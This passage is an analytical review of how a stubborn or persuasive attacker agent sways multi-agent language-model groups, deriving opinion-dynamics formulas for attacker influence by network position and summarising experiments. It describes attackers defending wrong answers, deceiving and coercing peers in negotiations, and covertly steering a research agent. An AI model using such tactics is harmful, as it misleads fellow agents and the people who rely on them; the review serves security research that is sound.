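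In a complete network, each honest agent gives the attacker an attention weight of w and the other honest agents 1 − w in total. All honest agents are in the same position, so they end up with the same weight x on the attacker's belief. Part of x comes directly from the attacker and part through honest peers the attacker has influenced, so x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x]. Solving for x gives x = ψw/[1 − ψ(1 − w)].

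An attacker at a leaf can reach the other leaves only through the honest hub, which gives the attacker an attention weight of w. If the hub ends up with a weight h on the attacker's belief, each of the other leaves ends up with ψh. The hub gives those leaves its remaining attention, 1 − w, so h = ψ[w + (1 − w)ψh], which gives h = ψw/[1 − ψ²(1 − w)].

The shares are averages over all N agents, including the attacker, which has a weight of 1. The numbers below use ψ = 0.6 and equal attention.

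| Attacker's position | Attacker's share | 6 agents, w = 0.2 | 101 agents, w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | [1 + (N − 1)ψ]/N | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Complete network | [1 + (N − 1)x]/N | 0.359 | 0.025 |
| Leaf of a star | [1 + h + (N − 2)ψh]/N | 0.262 | 0.015 |

The hub's formula has no attention weight because a leaf gives its only peer a weight of 1, however well that peer writes. It is the complete network's formula with w = 1. Adding 95 agents barely lowers the hub attacker's share, which drops only because the attacker's own belief is now one of 101 instead of one of six. In the complete network, the same growth reduces the attacker's share from 0.36 to 0.025, which is about two and a half times an even share.

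An honest hub gains from its position too. In the star of six with an attacker at a leaf, the hub's starting belief has a share of 0.32, more than the attacker's 0.26, though the hub is no more stubborn than the honest leaves.

Abedini and colleagues state that the order in the table (hub, complete network, leaf) holds for every network of three or more agents and for all ψ and w strictly between 0 and 1. Their printed proof compares expressions other than the ones they derived, but the result is correct. The attacker's share is larger at the hub than in the complete network because ψ is larger than x whenever w is below 1. It is smaller at a leaf than in the complete network because both h and ψh are smaller than x. But the comparison assumes the same w in each position. In the star of six, a persuasive attacker at a leaf has a share of 0.48 if it gets 0.9 of the hub's attention, compared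 with 0.36 for an attacker with equal attention in a complete network.

### When the share exceeds one half

Abedini and colleagues count the outcome as hijacked when the attacker's share is above one half. At the hub, this requires 1 + (N − 1)ψ > N/2, or

ψ > (N − 2) / [2(N − 1)]

In a complete network it requires (N − 1)x > (N − 2)/2. Inserting the formula for x and multiplying out gives 2(N − 1)ψw > (N − 2)(1 − ψ + ψw), and collecting the terms in w leaves

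w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ)

The same steps for a leaf give

w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / [2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²]

With six agents and a susceptibility of ψ = 0.6, an attacker at the hub of a star has a share above one half, since it needs only ψ > 0.4. In the complete network, an attacker needs an attention weight above 0.44 to pass one half, more than twice what it would get if agents divided their attention equally. A leaf attacker in the star needs 0.97 of the hub's attention. In a star of seven or more agents with the same susceptibility, a leaf can't reach one half even with all of the hub's attention.

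Agents can change their answers even when the attacker's share is below one half, the natural dividing line for an average of beliefs. Suppose a question has five options, and every honest agent starts with 0.4 on the right one and 0.15 on each of the others. The attacker is certain of a wrong one. In the complete network of six, the honest agents end up with 0.31 on the right option and 0.35 on the attacker's, so all five switch although the attacker's share is only 0.36. If they start with 0.8 on the right option and 0.05 on each of the others, they end up with 0.62 on the right option and 0.27 on the attacker's, and keep their answer. Abedini and colleagues call the attacker's share the "attack success rate" in their theory, but in their experiments the same term means the fraction of correct answers that turn wrong. A given share can go with an experimental success rate of zero or 100%,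 depending on how sure the honest agents were at the start.

### Attention against anchoring

As a network grows, the effect of the attacker's own belief on the average shrinks toward zero, and the three thresholds approach simpler limits. In the limit, an attacker at a hub needs ψ > 1/2, one in a complete network needs w > (1 − ψ)/ψ, and one at a leaf needs w > (1 − ψ²)/ψ². Because attention, w, cannot exceed 1, an attacker in a very large network can meet these last two thresholds only if ψ is above 0.5 in a complete network or above about 0.71 at a leaf.

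Whether an attacker can meet these conditions depends on how the attention it receives changes as the group grows. If honest agents weigh all their peers equally, w shrinks toward zero. The attacker's share then also goes to zero in a complete network and at a leaf, but approaches ψ at the hub. If the attacker writes persuasively enough to keep w fixed at any group size, its share approaches x in a complete network and ψh at a leaf. With ψ = 0.6 and w = 0.5, these limits are 0.43 and 0.22.

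The threshold for the complete network is easier to understand as a ratio. An honest agent's final belief contains the attacker's belief and honest starting beliefs in the proportion ψw to 1 − ψ. What it hears from its honest peers is, on average, already a blend in this proportion, so listening to them doesn't change the balance. In terms of the original settings, the proportion is

(1 − γ)(1 − α)w : γ

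In a large complete network, the attacker prevails if the part of each agent's update that comes directly from the attacker is larger than the part that comes from the agent's own starting belief.

When γ = 0, the right side is zero, so even a tiny w gives the attacker's belief all the weight in an honest agent's final belief. When γ is fixed above zero and attention is equal, the left side shrinks as the group grows, and the attacker's weight falls close to zero. The table shows this weight, x, for a complete network with equal attention and α = 0.5.

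| Anchoring γ | 6 agents | 101 agents | 1,001 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.331 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

In a group of 1,001 agents, a pull of one part in a thousand is enough to limit the attacker's share of the final belief to one third. In a group of six, the same pull has almost no effect, because each honest agent takes a tenth of every update directly from the attacker.

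These are final values, and lightly anchored groups take a long time to reach them. In a complete network, the distance to the final value is multiplied by (1 − γ)[1 − (1 − α)w] each round. With 101 agents and γ = 0.25, the attacker has about 95% of its final influence after ten rounds. With γ = 0.01, it has only 14%, a weight of 0.046. In an unanchored group of the same size, its weight would be 0.049 by then. A ten-round experiment could hardly distinguish these last two groups, even though the attacker's weight eventually reaches 1 in the unanchored group and only about a third in the anchored one.

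### What holds in every connected network

Abedini and colleagues conclude that "in general network topologies" a single highly stubborn or persuasive agent can dominate the collective outcome. Their proof covers every connected network for unanchored groups, but for anchored groups they prove only that the average final belief is some weighted average of the starting beliefs. Their closed forms, thresholds and limits apply to stars and complete networks. By their formulas, an agent that is only stubborn has almost no influence in a large, anchored complete network with equal attention. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they more cautiously offer "conditions under which" stubborn, persuasive agents can dominate.

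Still, in an anchored group with any network, an honest agent's final weight on the attacker is at most ψ, because it equals ψ times an average of its peers' weights, none of which can exceed 1. A star with the attacker at its hub gives every honest agent exactly this maximum, so no other network of the same size and susceptibility is worse.

Distance also limits the attacker's influence when agents are anchored to their prior beliefs; without anchoring, it only delays the takeover. A random walk from an agent d links away must pass at least d chances to stop before reaching the attacker, so that agent's weight on the attacker is at most ψᵈ. With ψ = 0.6, an agent four links away puts a weight of at most 0.13 on the attacker.

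The formula for the complete network also applies to other networks, as long as every honest agent gives the attacker the same attention weight. The links among the honest agents make no difference. For example, the attacker could be an account that everybody in a large population follows, while each honest agent also has three other contacts. If each honest agent divides its attention equally among these four, w is 1/4 at any population size, and with ψ = 0.6 the attacker's belief has a weight of 0.27 in every honest agent's belief. A popular hub can therefore keep the same influence over each agent as the population grows, without being especially persuasive.

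Boudourides also derives a formula for how the settled beliefs respond when one agent's susceptibility changes. It implies that making an honest agent more susceptible cannot reduce the attacker's share in any network. The attacker gains most when that agent's peers already lean toward the attacker's position and many others listen to the agent.

*On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (Wang, Xing and Johansson, 2024) shows that final opinions in a random network concentrate around those of the expected network as the number of agents grows, provided that the stubborn agents are well connected to the others. If every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, the expected network is a complete one with equal weights. An attacker with a typical number of links in a large random network should therefore have about as small a share as in a large complete network.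 Networks with a few large hubs have no comparable shortcut, so one must calculate the share from the matrix for the attacker's actual position.

### An experiment with people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the effect of position in networks of 40 people, who estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Participants first answered alone, then revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average answer of their network neighbours. More accurate answers earned more money. In the decentralised networks, every participant had four neighbours. Each centralised network was a star, with a randomly chosen participant at the hub. Participants did not know the shape of their network, and a hub's average looked the same on screen as anyone else's. Becker (2018), in a dissertation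 of the same title, reports 1,360 participants in total, including 320 in control groups who revised without seeing other people's answers.

In the decentralised networks, the error of the group's average estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations over 13 trials. In the star networks, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the first estimate of the hub, the person in the middle, pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Becker reports a correlation of 0.92 between the hub's initial distance from the group average and the group's later shift.

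These hubs revised their answers like everyone else, so they were not stubborn agents, and their own error dropped from 0.98 to 0.78. Becker and colleagues also measured how much weight people gave their previous answer when revising. Among the more than 80% whose revisions fell between their own answer and their neighbours' average, the mean weight was 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. If everyone had used exactly these weights, the hub's first estimate would make up about 44% of the group's final average, compared with 2.5% under equal influence. A hub that refused to revise would have reached about 55%. In a discussion this short, most of a hub's influence therefore comes from its position, and stubbornness adds comparatively little.

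The rise from 0.63 to 0.74 is consistent with anchoring. A person who has moved towards their neighbours' answers but feels pulled back to their own first answer will seem more resistant at the second revision. But people may also tire of revising, and two revisions are too few to separate these explanations.

The decentralised groups improved partly because accurate people revised less. Becker and colleagues found that, among people whose estimates were equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger errors made larger revisions. The people who revised least therefore tended to be more accurate, and they also had more influence. An attacker can gain influence by refusing to revise too, but it doesn't make the group more accurate.

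This experiment is better evidence about position than about persuasion, because participants exchanged numbers without arguments and a hub could not win extra attention by writing well. No one was told to mislead the group, either. A hub with a large share of the influence also does not always make the group less accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation on accuracy depends on how the first estimates are distributed. If the crowd's average is badly off, a single influential person may well pull it closer to the truth.

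## Whether language models follow the averaging model

The people in Becker's experiment exchanged only numbers, so averaging was an easy rule for them to follow. Agents built on language models exchange sentences, and nobody programs them to average. Experiments from 2026 give conflicting results on whether they do. In small groups that argue over multiple-choice questions, the anchored model fits closely, and an attacker does the most damage from the center of a star-shaped network. In experiments that measure single exchanges and extend the results to thousands of agents, the averaging rule fails and stubborn agents barely change the others' opinions.

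### Small groups that argue

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four, six and eight agents, in which one agent was an attacker that defended a wrong answer. The groups discussed 100 everyday multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 questions from ToolBench, where agents choose the right software tool for a user's request from a list of five names. In one ToolBench question, a user is planning a stargazing trip, and the options include an astronomy tool and a tool for Covid statistics in Trinidad. Each discussion lasted ten rounds and used one of six models, the smallest with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

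The agents never see the equation. After each discussion, Abedini and colleagues searched for the values of anchoring, peer resistance and attention that brought the beliefs the equation predicted closest to those the agents had reported. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an equation that does no better than always predicting the average. R² ranged from 0.851 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.982 for Gemini 3 Flash.

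A formula with several adjustable values can fit almost any short, smooth curve, so the researchers also tested whether it could predict later rounds. They estimated the values from rounds 0 to 7 and used the formula to predict rounds 8, 9 and 10, where R² was between 0.766 and 0.968. Re-estimating the values after every new round improved the forecast for all six models, which suggests that the agents' weights shift during a discussion, although the formula holds them fixed.

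This forecast is a weaker test than its R² makes it seem. Most of these networks settle in fewer than ten rounds, so beliefs in round 8 usually look much like those in round 7. A forecast that beliefs have stopped changing might also score well, but Abedini and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The prompts that set agreeableness also make the formula fit better, because agents that obey them will look like agents with fixed weights. A moderately agreeable agent, for example, is told to shift by 30 to 40% if a peer exposes a real gap in its reasoning and by at most 5 to 10% otherwise.

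He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* that most of their models fit the anchored formula, with over 80% of the weight on the discussion and the rest on the starting belief. But they had a similar difficulty, because their prompt for these runs invited the agents to consider their initial beliefs, while their prompt for the plain averaging runs left those beliefs out. Mistral Large fit worst, as its smaller relative Ministral did in the study by Abedini and colleagues.

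Both studies estimate the weights from the same discussions that they then describe with the formula. Predicting an attack would require weights that also hold for new questions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) builds on the fit by Abedini and colleagues but lets each agent's influence depend on the question, so weights estimated from a question about jellyfish may not apply to one about software.

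### Attack success by position

Abedini and colleagues measure an attack's success on the questions that all honest agents get right at the end of a discussion without an attacker. They then add the attacker and calculate the fraction of honest agents on those questions that start with the right answer and finish with a wrong one. Across models and settings, this attack success rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf.

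These rates are close to the attacker's shares calculated earlier for six agents with ψ = 0.6 (0.67, 0.36 and 0.26), but only by coincidence. Those shares are averages over all six agents, including the attacker, and the honest agents alone put an average weight of only 0.60, 0.23 and 0.11 on the attacker's belief. The success rate also depends on how sure the honest agents were at the start, so the experiment can test the predicted order of the three positions but cannot confirm the size of the shares.

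The order holds for each of the six models. The table averages the published results for groups of six over both sets of questions and four settings of the honest agents' traits.

| Model | R² of the fit | No attacker | Hub | Complete | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
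| GPT-5 mini | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The choice of language model matters about as much as position in the network. In a complete network, an attacker turned two thirds of Gemini's correct answers wrong but less than a tenth of GPT-5 mini's, although the formula fits both models almost perfectly. A good fit shows that some set of weights describes the discussion, but those weights may make the group either easy or hard to sway.

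Averaging does not easily explain how agreeableness affected some of the models. In the averaging model, making honest agents more susceptible can never reduce the attacker's share. Gemini's results fit this, since attacks in complete networks succeeded at a rate of 0.93 against highly agreeable agents and 0.40 against moderately agreeable ones. With GPT-5 mini, the rate in complete networks was lower against highly agreeable agents (0.03) than against moderately agreeable ones (0.16), and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. But when the attacker was at the hub, high agreeableness made both of these models much easier to sway (0.83 versus 0.47 for GPT-5 mini).

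These two models are probably following the majority. In a complete network of six, an agreeable agent receives messages from four honest peers and one attacker, so following the majority protects it. A leaf receives messages only from the hub, so it has no majority to follow. The averaging model could reproduce this only if agreeable agents also gave the attacker much less weight. The order of the three positions therefore supports the claim that hubs are dangerous, but it is weak evidence for averaging, since agents that follow a majority would also be easiest to sway from the hub.

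Abedini and colleagues print one discussion that shows how large the weights can get. A user wants to send a text message, and all five honest agents choose the tool SMS_v2. The attacker, at a leaf, argues that this name is a decoy and that the real messaging tool is "petFood". The hub switches after one round and the other honest agents after two. The starting belief shown for an honest agent puts 0.7 on SMS_v2 and 0.1 on petFood. If the other honest agents started with the same belief, the attacker's weight in the hub's new belief must have been more than 0.375 for petFood to rank first, whereas equal attention would give the attacker at most 0.2. By the end, an honest agent puts only 0.0025 on SMS_v2, so its starting belief has almost no weight left, as if the agents had no anchoring on this question.

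### Earlier experiments on team structure

Before anyone fitted opinion formulas to these systems, researchers compared team structures directly. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put one attacker among six agents built on GPT-4o-mini and let them discuss for ten rounds. The version published in 2025 reports that the honest agents' accuracy on 153 factual statements fell from 95.0% to 66.8% in the star network, from 94.1% to 80.4% in the complete network and from 93.5% to 84.2% in the chain. The researchers concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. Attempts to spread prejudice failed in every network structure, probably because the models recognise prejudice more easily than a plausible falsehood.

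The attacker's position explains their numbers better than the amount of connection. The complete network has the most links, yet it finished ahead of a ring (78.2%) and a tree (75.0%). Yu and colleagues also published, for each topology, the share of shortest paths that involve the attacker, and these figures imply that the attacker sat at the hub of the star but at the end of the chain. (Their star also differs from the usual one, because its efficiency score of 0.833 matches a hub whose leaves form a ring. A pure star of six would score 0.667.)

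Yu and colleagues also calculated the attacker's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for agents whose neighbours are themselves well connected. On the factual statements, final accuracy falls as this score rises, from the chain to the ring and the complete network (which tie), then the tree, then the star. The rank correlation is −0.90. A strong negative correlation is what one should expect if a more central attacker does more harm, but they treat it as a failure of graph measures to predict safety. The correlation also held on commonsense questions, but not on mathematics problems, where the final accuracies of all five topologies were within three percentage points of one another.

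*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to persuade the others. The researchers placed one such agent in six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which wrote code, solved mathematics problems, and translated and judged texts. Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams.

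Differences between the experiments can explain why these results seem to contradict both findings about stars and chains. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found hierarchy safest, but their faulty agent was always a subordinate, such as one of two debaters under a judge. This corresponds to an attacker at a leaf of a star, the weakest position in the formulas. A faulty judge might have produced the opposite ranking. The chain does well in *NetSafe* because each agent answers the question for itself. In a linear software team, the tester receives only the faulty coder's code, so no agent downstream has an independent answer.

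Later work makes a general ranking of topologies look unlikely. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measures how often agents complete harmful requests. On one set of computer tasks, a single agent did so in 4.5% of cases, a star in 9.1%, a mesh (in which agents communicate directly with one another) in 13.6% and a chain in 15.9%. On a set of browser tasks, the mesh was safer than a single agent or any other multi-agent arrangement. The harmful requests in these tests come from the user, so we can learn little from them about stubborn agents, but they show that the safest topology changes with the task.

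### Measuring one exchange at a time

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured the update rule directly before studying any group. Dhayalkar tested eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on 45 statements, of which 15 are true, 15 are popular falsehoods (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 are uncertain. Dhayalkar wrote a confidence level into the conversation as though the model had already given it, added a peer's estimate, and asked the model for an updated figure. The tests covered seven starting levels, seven peer levels and four wordings, plus controls without a peer, for a total of 73,080 exchanges across the eight models.

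To avoid random variation in the answers, Dhayalkar read the probability that the model assigned to each possible two-digit answer and used these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the answers. The method is precise, but the average can differ from anything the model would write. For example, a model equally likely to answer 5% or 95% is recorded as having a belief of 0.5.

The realized weight expresses how far an agent moves towards its peer:

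realized weight = (new belief − old belief) / (peer's belief − old belief)

Suppose an assistant puts 0.2 on the city hotel and hears 0.8 from a peer. If it moves to 0.5, the realized weight is the size of its move divided by the initial gap, 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If it moves past its peer to 0.92, the weight is 1.2. If it moves away from its peer to 0.14, the move counts as negative and the weight is −0.1. In the anchored model, an agent that hears one peer while still at its starting belief has a realized weight of (1 − γ)(1 − α), which always lies between 0 and 1.

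Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of updates ended outside the range between the agent's old belief and its peer's. Some of these updates had little to do with the peer. In a seventh of the exchanges the two beliefs were equal, so any change left the range, and the models also changed their answers when Dhayalkar simply asked them to reconsider. Only 4% to 38% of updates both left the range and went against this spontaneous drift, and at most 13% did for the four largest models. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also reports that beliefs left the range of initial opinions during group discussions, but only in some model families. No choice of γ, α and w can reproduce such moves.

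When an agent and its peer disagreed by at least 0.3, the agent moved away from the peer in 5% (Mistral-7B) to 24% (Gemma-2-9B) of exchanges. Dhayalkar calls this repulsion but doesn't correct the figures for drift. An agent that would have lowered its estimate anyway counts as repelled if its peer's estimate was higher.

If two agents give each other equal weight, averaging should also leave their joint average unchanged. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average rose by 0.23 on true statements and 0.25 on false ones, a drift towards agreeing with a statement whether or not it is true. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 0.19 on true statements and fell by 0.09 on false ones, which looks more like the effect of the model's knowledge. Only the two smallest models drifted about equally on true and false statements.

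### From pairs to populations

Dhayalkar next formed groups of 12 real agents, each of which heard one neighbour per round for eight rounds. The 640 groups covered eight models, four topologies and four statements, two of them false: that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. On the false statements, groups of Gemma-3-4B ended with an average belief of 0.79, groups of Qwen2.5-7B with 0.73 and groups of Llama-3.1-8B with 0.14. Final belief varied by up to 0.82 between models, but by at most 0.11 between topologies for the same model.

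In the single exchanges, Gemma-3-4B's and Qwen2.5-7B's belief in false statements drifted slightly downwards, yet their groups came to believe two of those statements. The average drift in pairs therefore does not reliably predict where a group ends up, at least for models whose drift is close to zero.

For populations of 10,000, Dhayalkar replaced the models with lookup tables built from the single exchanges. In each of 30 rounds, every simulated agent met a random neighbour and took its new belief from the table. The tables predicted the real agents' next move better than averaging did; averaging's error was 1.28 to 4.05 times as large. A simulated agent's next belief depends only on its current belief and its neighbour's, so it cannot remember an argument or return to its starting belief.

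Small effects of wording accumulated in these simulations. Four versions were compared, in which every agent stated its estimate neutrally, with certainty, as a guess or at greater length. With Qwen2.5-7B, length made little difference, with a final average of 0.76 for neutral messages and 0.73 for long ones. Expressing certainty lowered the average to 0.48, and presenting the estimate as a guess lowered it to 0.49. Because all agents in each version used the same wording, the comparison does not show whether a single confident agent would persuade hesitant ones.

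Dhayalkar also made up to 10% of the agents stubborn, resetting their belief to 0.95 after every round. This moved the final average belief by at most 0.15, and part of that shift came from counting the stubborn agents themselves in the average. For comparison, suppose each ordinary agent moved halfway towards one neighbour's belief every round. If a tenth of those neighbours were stubborn, the gap between the ordinary agents' average belief and 0.95 would shrink by 5% a round. After 30 rounds it would have shrunk by 79%, so an average that started at 0.5 would have reached 0.85.

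The stubborn agents did prevent agreement. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%, and with Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 100% to zero. Some of this drop follows from the definition of consensus. Dhayalkar counts a run as consensus if the standard deviation of beliefs is below 0.12, apparently over all agents. If nine tenths of a population agree perfectly on 0.3 and the rest stay at 0.95, the standard deviation is already 0.195. But the definition cannot explain all of Llama's result, because some of the runs used a true statement, and in those the ordinary agents' beliefs also ended up high, like the stubborn agents'.

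### Speed and destination

Dhayalkar bases the title's claim mainly on a measure called algebraic connectivity, which is zero if a network is split into separate pieces and rises as the network becomes harder to cut in two. Across 27 simulated networks, algebraic connectivity and the average number of links together explained none of the variation in the final average belief.

The classical theory predicts the same result. In it, algebraic connectivity governs how quickly agents agree, while their starting beliefs and influence determine what they agree on. If starting beliefs are randomly distributed across a large network without dominant hubs, the final average should be close to the starting average however well connected the network is. Algebraic connectivity also doesn't depend on which agent is stubborn, so its failure to predict the final average doesn't show whether an attacker at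 a hub has an advantage.

Another of Dhayalkar's results fits the averaging model less well. Under the averaging model, the starting average and the fraction of stubborn agents should explain most of the variation in outcomes, but they explained between almost none and 23% of it, depending on the language model. With the two smallest language models, populations that started at 0.3 finished in the same place as those that started at 0.7.

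Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested separately how fast agents converge and what opinion they converge on. They put 20 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash into random, ring-shaped or complete networks and had them discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. One prompt set each agent's initial stance as for, against or neutral. Another set the weight it should give its own opinion (80% or 60%), with the rest split equally among its neighbours. A second model then rated each message on a scale from "against" to "for".

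The agents usually came to agree, but not on the opinion DeGroot's averaging model predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions had a root mean squared error of 0.32. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the model predicted the right category 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism tended to shift in its favour.

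The time the agents took to agree did match the theory. The second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is the fraction of the most persistent disagreement that survives each round. If it is 0.9, disagreement should halve about every 6.6 rounds. Over 110 experiments, the measured halving times closely followed this prediction, and better-connected networks agreed sooner. Topology therefore affects at least how long an attacker or defender has before a group of language-model agents settles.

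### Whose beliefs the agents return to

Abedini and colleagues cite the poor fit of plain averaging as a reason to add anchoring. But anchoring to the assigned starting opinions would have worsened Yazici and colleagues' prediction, because it would have tied the predicted outcome more closely to opinions that had little effect. The experiments differ in several other ways that could explain the conflict.

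| | Abedini and colleagues | Yazici and colleagues | Dhayalkar, real groups | Dhayalkar, simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 to 8 | 20 | 12 | 10,000 |
| Rounds | 10 | 80 | 8 | 30 |
| Parameters | 14 billion or more | not stated | 0.5 to 9 billion | tables from the same models |
| Messages | answers with reasons | written opinions | a number | a number |
| Honest agents' starting beliefs | the model's own | set by prompt | set by the experimenter | set by the experimenter |
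| Belief read from | stated probabilities | another model's rating | probabilities of answers | tables |
| Stubborn agents | one, at a chosen position | none | none | up to 10% |

Differences in where the starting beliefs came from probably explain most of the conflict. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, each honest agent first works out its own answer and then rereads the question in every round. Its starting belief is the model's own view, so a pull towards one is also a pull towards the other. In the other two studies, the experimenters gave the agents positions that the model might not hold. When the two differed, the agents drifted towards the model's view. Agents may therefore be anchored, but to the underlying model's view rather than to the position they started from.

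This would also explain why stubborn agents had so little effect in the simulations. An agent pulled back to the model's view in every exchange behaves like an anchored agent, even though the lookup table doesn't store its starting belief. An attacker could then easily move a group towards an answer its model already leans towards, but would find it hard to move the group away from a fact the model has learned well. Adding agents built on the same model would also bring little independent judgement, since they would all return to the same view.

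For an assistant with an owner, it matters most whether an assigned position lasts. Yazici and colleagues gave the opening stance only in the first prompt, though they repeated the weights in later rounds. An owner's wish that stays in the system prompt should hold better than a stance given once, but none of these experiments tests it against an attacker.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Dhayalkar's models are far smaller than those of Abedini and colleagues, but among the eight models, size did not determine which groups believed falsehoods. Larger models also distort beliefs. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the belief an agent is supposed to express with the belief its messages convey. GPT-5.4 exaggerated in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted everything downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified negative positions. When easily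 swayed agents averaged such messages, distortions that leaned in one direction accumulated into a confident but wrong consensus without any attacker.

Group size is harder to rule out. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes that the good fits come from small groups, where a single attacker supplies a large share of what everyone hears. The content of the messages may matter just as much. Dhayalkar's stubborn agents only repeat "95%", while the attacker in the text-message discussion invented a reason why the obvious answer was a trap. Repeating a number gives the other agents nothing new to consider, so the weak effect of a thousand such agents is poor evidence about the effect of one agent that argues its case.

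## What makes one agent persuade another

The averaging model takes attention weights and susceptibility as given. Among language models, both arise in single exchanges, where one agent reads another's message and then keeps or changes its answer. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counts such exchanges unusually directly. Three models diagnosed plant diseases from photographs, read each other's reasoning and revised their diagnoses. The paper attributes each change to the peer whose reasoning the agent cited.

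The three models differed greatly in how easily they were swayed. Qwen-VL changed its verdict 1,206 times, GPT-4.1 267 times and Grok-4.20 only 27 times. Of Qwen-VL's changes, 882 followed GPT-4.1's reasoning and 324 followed Grok's, which would correspond to attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights are rough, because a peer can get credit only when it disagrees.

Nobody told Grok to hold out or to mislead the others, but it revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. So a stubborn agent that is often wrong can arise without an attacker. Most of Grok's influence came from having a susceptible listener, GPT-4.1, which changed its verdict more often for Qwen-VL (145 times) than for Grok (122).

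### Arguments, lies and threats

In the experiments that included the two scheduling assistants, Smith and colleagues instructed one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. In three of their five settings, a reviewing agent decides whether to approve another agent's request. In the pooled results from these three, the instruction to persuade raised the approval rate by 17.7 percentage points, the instruction to deceive by 35.5 and the instruction to coerce by 15.0.

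Those figures cover only runs in which the attacker used the assigned method and broke none of its other instructions. Across all runs, the effects were 18.9, 31.2 and 5.7 points. The effect of coercion dropped the most, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. Both sets of figures probably overstate the effect of the messages themselves, because runs with an attacker continued after a rejection, while baseline runs ended at the first decision. Some approvals may have come simply from asking again.

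The table shows how the three instructions compare in the scheduling negotiations, where the attacker otherwise got its favourite slot in 2.7% of runs.

| Instruction | Attacker's favourite slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

Smith and colleagues scored each result as 1 for the favourite slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a bad one or no meeting. Deception raised the attacker's average score by 0.28, while persuasion barely changed it. When negotiations failed, it was usually because the target, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the attacker rejected it. The coercion runs had eight turns instead of twelve, so their share of failures is probably too high. A stubborn agent loses nothing by holding out in the averaging model because the others can't walk away, but if they walk away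 from a negotiation, the agent's owner gets no meeting.

The remaining setting is closer to ordinary teamwork. Two research agents worked on the same problem and shared a forum. One had a hidden instruction to steer the other towards an unproductive line of research. A grading model read the target's whole session and scored how far its final direction had moved. Persuasion raised the share of sessions in which the target substantially changed direction by 21.4 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced another copy of itself. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 pairs of models, and no pair showed a significant decrease.

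This is better evidence of persuasion than a changed quiz answer, because the target put its own work into the new direction. But following a colleague's suggestion is part of a collaborator's job. Smith and colleagues measured only movement towards the attacker's goal, so their results can't distinguish a careful target from one that ignores everybody.

For attackers, too, compliance is hard to separate from ability. Smith and colleagues note that earlier experiments, including *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), assigned the persuader its role, so they are better evidence that a model can follow instructions than that it would plan such influence by itself. Their own attackers also acted on instructions. This limitation matters less for an open population, where an agent's owner can write that instruction.

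### What counts as success

Published persuasion rates depend heavily on how a study defines persuasion. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to change the attitude of a "voter", which was the same model every time. They counted any shift towards the persuader's side as a success, so a voter that moved by the smallest possible amount and kept its opinion counted as persuaded. By this measure, the rates ranged from 82.2% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

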